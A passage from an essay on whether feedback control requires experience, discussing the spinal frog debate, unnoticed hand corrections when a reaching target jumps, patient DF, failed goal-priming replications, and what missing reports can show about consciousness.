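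Pflüger's English ally G. H. Lewes argued that a decapitated animal will show any behaviour we take as a sign of sensation and will, so we must either credit the headless frog with sensation or deny it to the intact one. Lewes overstated the resemblance, because a frog without its cerebral hemispheres never moves unless something prompts it, and will starve rather than feed itself. He had originally counted spontaneous action as a sign of volition, but Klein notes that he later dropped this criterion.

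Huxley went further and argued that consciousness never guides behaviour, even in people, but only accompanies it, as a steam whistle accompanies the work of a locomotive. The frog doesn't support this, because even if some goal-directed movement happens without consciousness, consciousness could still guide other behaviour.

Huxley's human evidence was a French sergeant with a head wound. Every two to four weeks, for 15 to 30 hours, the sergeant entered a state in which he walked, dressed, ate and smoked, but showed no pain when doctors stuck pins in him, and drank vinegar as readily as water. If he bumped into an obstacle, he felt it with his hands and went round it. Huxley argued from the frog that the sergeant might have no consciousness at all. But Huxley had inferred that the frog's spinal cord was unconscious from what injured men report, and the sergeant made no such report. When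 someone put the sergeant's cane in his hand, he felt the handle, called out to "Henri" and announced that at least twenty men were coming, which sounds more like a man dreaming than an insensible machine.

William James thought that the two sides' arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity". According to Klein, no experiment ever settled the dispute. Physiologists came to accept Huxley's view because research that explained movement mechanically was so productive, and by 1911 a Harvard laboratory manual simply stated that purposive movements are not necessarily intended. The success of this research is a good reason to explain the frog's wiping without mentioning feeling, but it doesn't show that the spinal cord feels nothing.

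### Reaching for a target that jumps

In healthy people, researchers can compare what the hand does with what the person reports. When a light appears off to one side, the eyes jump to it after about 200 milliseconds, and the hand sets off 50 to 100 milliseconds later. In 1986 Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc moved the light a short way on random trials while people's eyes were still moving towards it, and hid the hand from view once it started to move. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013), a review co-written by Pélisson and Prablanc, says that nobody could report a jump. Yet the hand's landing point shifted with the light, by the same distance, and the reach took about as long as usual.

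People don't notice the light's jump partly because the brain suppresses vision during rapid eye movements, and partly because their eyes usually land about 10% short of the target. If a light is 30 centimetres away, the eyes might land at 27. If the light moves to 33 during the eye movement, the gap is 6 centimetres instead of 3, which is still small enough to be mistaken for an ordinary eye movement error.

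In a later experiment, Prablanc and Olivier Martin moved the light sideways, so the hand had to change direction. The hand began to turn about 142 to 167 milliseconds after the jump and corrected roughly 90% of the error. These reaches took 65 to 80 milliseconds longer than the usual 420. Seeing the hand made little difference, so the correction did not depend on visually comparing the hand with the light. Prablanc and Martin concluded that the brain compares the light's new position with an estimate of where the hand is, based on feeling from the arm, a copy of the commands sent to it, or both. A patient with no feeling of limb position could also make fast corrections, which suggests that the copy can be enough.

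This is negative feedback in the full sense, because the position of the light is the set point, the estimated position of the hand is the measured state, and the difference between them drives the arm. Like other feedback loops, it needs time to work. Another team found no corrections when people made very fast reaches of about 210 milliseconds.

The experiments are good evidence that people can correct an error without noticing the error or the correction. They don't show that the whole process happened without experience. The participants saw the light before and after it moved and knew they were reaching for it, but they didn't notice that its position had changed.

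### Corrections that come first

In other experiments, people do notice the change, but only after the hand has responded. Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, moved an object just as people began to reach for it. They asked people to correct the movement and to say "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the change. The hand's acceleration peaked at 107 milliseconds when the object moved, compared with 120 when it stayed still, but people said "Tah!" 420 milliseconds after the object moved. They said it just as late when they were not reaching, so the reach had not delayed it.

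The gap of more than 300 milliseconds overstates the delay in awareness, because even a simple sound takes time to produce. Perhaps people became aware of the movement at 200 milliseconds and spent the rest of the time producing the sound. The correction would still have come first, but by much less.

Some corrections happen even when people are trying to do something else. In a study that Gaveau and colleagues describe, people had to stop their hand at once if the target jumped, but the hand often followed the target anyway. In another, people had to point to the side opposite the jump. The hand first moved towards the target, as it does after about 125 milliseconds in ordinary pointing, and turned the right way only at about 200. Johnson, van Beers and Haggard (2002), in *Action and awareness in pointing tasks*, used jumps of 10 centimetres to compare people's awareness when they followed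 the target and when they moved the opposite way. When people followed the target, they were less aware of their corrections, and became aware of them later, than their movements would suggest. When they had to go the opposite way, this mismatch disappeared. Johnson and colleagues suggest that these deliberate corrections need an additional, slower system with access to awareness.

The loop can therefore keep guiding the reach toward the target for a moment after the person's goal has changed. This is evidence against the idea that the loop only carries out what the person consciously wants at the time, although the person did start the reach.

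### Whether people really missed the change

People sometimes say they saw nothing because they are unsure and don't want to guess. Experimenters can reduce this problem by making them choose an answer. Chua and Enns (2005), in *What the hand can't tell the eye*, showed nine students a target and a second light above it. While the students' eyes were moving, one of the lights jumped 2 centimetres, and on some trials one light also went out for a tenth of a second. The students pointed at the target and then said which light had jumped.

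They nearly always picked the light that had gone out, even if it had stayed in the same place. But the blanking had no effect on where their hands landed. On average, their hands landed 13 millimetres short of the target's original position when it jumped nearer, and 19 millimetres beyond it when it jumped further away.

In a second experiment, Chua and Enns asked eight other students to stop pointing as soon as they saw the target jump. If the information that guided the hand were available to them, it should have helped them detect the jump. Instead, they stopped or withdrew their hand more than 90% of the time when the target went out, even if it had not moved, and less than 10% of the time when it jumped but the other light went out.

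Chua and Enns conclude that the information guiding the hand is not accessible to awareness, which is convincing for the trials on which one light went out. But when both went out, the students in the first experiment correctly named the one that had jumped about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some information about jumps evidently reaches awareness, though a misleading blink can override it. And the students who were fooled had a vivid but mistaken experience of the lights, rather than no experience at all.

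Merritt, Seergobin and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Online Motor Control Is Intact in Parkinson’s Disease*, used a stricter test with 14 patients and 14 healthy people. In separate blocks, participants saw two displays and had to say in which one the light jumped. They were right 80.1% of the time for 7-centimetre jumps and 50.3% for 3.5-centimetre jumps, which is no better than chance. When they reached for the same lights, their hands followed both sizes of jump. The hand's path began to change 26% to 34% of the way to the target for small jumps and 13% to 18% of the way for large ones.

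Everyone had to choose, so caution can't explain the failure to detect small jumps. But the participants were not reaching when they made these judgements, so Merritt and colleagues did not measure what people noticed during the corrections. In *Automatic adjustments toward unseen visual targets during grasping movements*, Chen and Saunders used a pattern to hide the change. As people reached for a shape, it appeared for 33 milliseconds at a different size or turned by 20 degrees, and then the pattern covered it. People saw only the pattern, but their hands still adjusted towards the unseen shape.

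### Patient DF

Brain damage can produce a much larger and more lasting gap between what people do and what they can report. In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning left a woman known as DF unable to recognise objects by their shape. In 1991 Goodale, David Milner and colleagues reported that she couldn't say how a slot was tilted, or turn a card in her hand to match it. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. She also couldn't use her finger and thumb to show how wide a block was, but when she reached to pick it up, her grip opened to suit its width before she touched it.

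Goodale and Milner proposed that one pathway in the brain supports conscious perception of objects and another guides action. On their view, DF had lost much of the perception pathway and kept the action pathway. But when Marc Himmelbach and colleagues later compared her with a larger group of healthy people, they found that some of her movements were less normal than the early reports suggested.

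Thomas Schenk suggested that DF might have been using touch to correct her next grasp, since she felt how wide each block was when she picked it up. In 2012 he used a mirror to make her reach for the image of a block. When her fingers closed on nothing, her grip no longer matched the width of the block she saw. In 2014 Robert Whitwell and colleagues tested her with a setup in which her fingers always closed on a block of the same width, whatever the width of the block she saw. Her grip still matched the block she saw. She seems to have needed to touch something, but not to feel the correct width.

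DF's case suggests that visual information about shape can guide an action without being available for report. It is weaker evidence about feedback than the reaching experiments, because someone can open their grip correctly before contact without correcting an error. DF was also conscious, could see colours and textures, and knew that she was picking up a block. The philosopher Morgan Wallhagen has suggested that she might experience shapes without being able to identify or describe them.

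### Pursuing a goal without knowing it

The reaching experiments involve a spatial goal. In 2001 the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues claimed that people can also pursue an abstract goal, such as doing well, without knowing they have it. They gave students a word puzzle containing either neutral words or words such as "win" and "achieve". The students who had seen the achievement words found more words in later puzzles. In another experiment, 57% of the students given achievement words kept working after a signal to stop, compared with 22% of the others. Bargh and colleagues argued that the words had activated a goal, since people persist with goals when interrupted.

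In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of the experiments and found no effect in either. The first had 98 participants, and those who had seen the achievement words did slightly worse than the others. The second had 66 participants and included a five-minute delay that Bargh and colleagues had found to strengthen the effect.

These failures make it hard to trust the original results, but they don't rule out a small effect. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined many experiments in which words were supposed to influence behaviour, and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. If that is the true size, an experiment with 98 people in two equal groups would detect it less than 40% of the time, and one with 66 people about a quarter of the time, so the chance that both would miss it is nearly half.

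Even a reliable effect would provide little evidence about feedback without experience, because the students were conscious of reading the words and of trying to solve the puzzles. At most, they didn't know why they were trying so hard. No one has identified a set point or an error signal for "doing well" either, so we don't know whether a feedback loop was involved.

### What a missing report can show

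All the human evidence rests on the assumption that people don't experience what they can't report. Michel (2019), in *Consciousness Science Underdetermined*, traces the disagreement over this assumption to the nineteenth century. Stanislas Dehaene and others hold that consciousness and reportability are equivalent, while Ned Block and others think that people experience more than they can report. Michel suggests that the dispute has lasted because each side can keep its theory whatever the experiments find.

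The simpler explanation of the target-jump results is that people did not experience the small jumps. Someone who agrees with Block could say instead that people briefly experienced the jumps but lost the experience before they could report it. Their score of 50.3% on a forced choice doesn't refute this, but such an experience would have had no detectable effect on what they said or chose, and we have no independent reason to believe in it.

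If this explanation is right, people can sense a change and correct for it without experiencing the change, and the corrections they fail to notice are the ones most like a thermostat's. We therefore can't attribute experience to thermostats on the grounds that correcting errors is always felt in humans.

Unnoticed corrections during reaching don't show that a thermostat feels nothing. The reaching loop works inside a conscious person, who chose to reach and can see the light. Her report that she noticed no jump is about her own experience, so it covers the loop only as far as the loop's activity affects her. Lewes could say of her arm what he said of the frog's legs, that the part controlling it might have its own experience that she isn't aware of. This is hard to believe of a few circuits in a brain, but her report can't rule it out, just as the injured man's report couldn't rule out feeling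 in his lower spinal cord.

The spinal frog is closer to a thermostat because it has no conscious brain to set its goals, so it also cannot report whether it feels the acid. Separating a feedback loop from a conscious animal makes it a better example of an isolated feedback system, but removes the only source of reports about whether the loop involves any feeling.
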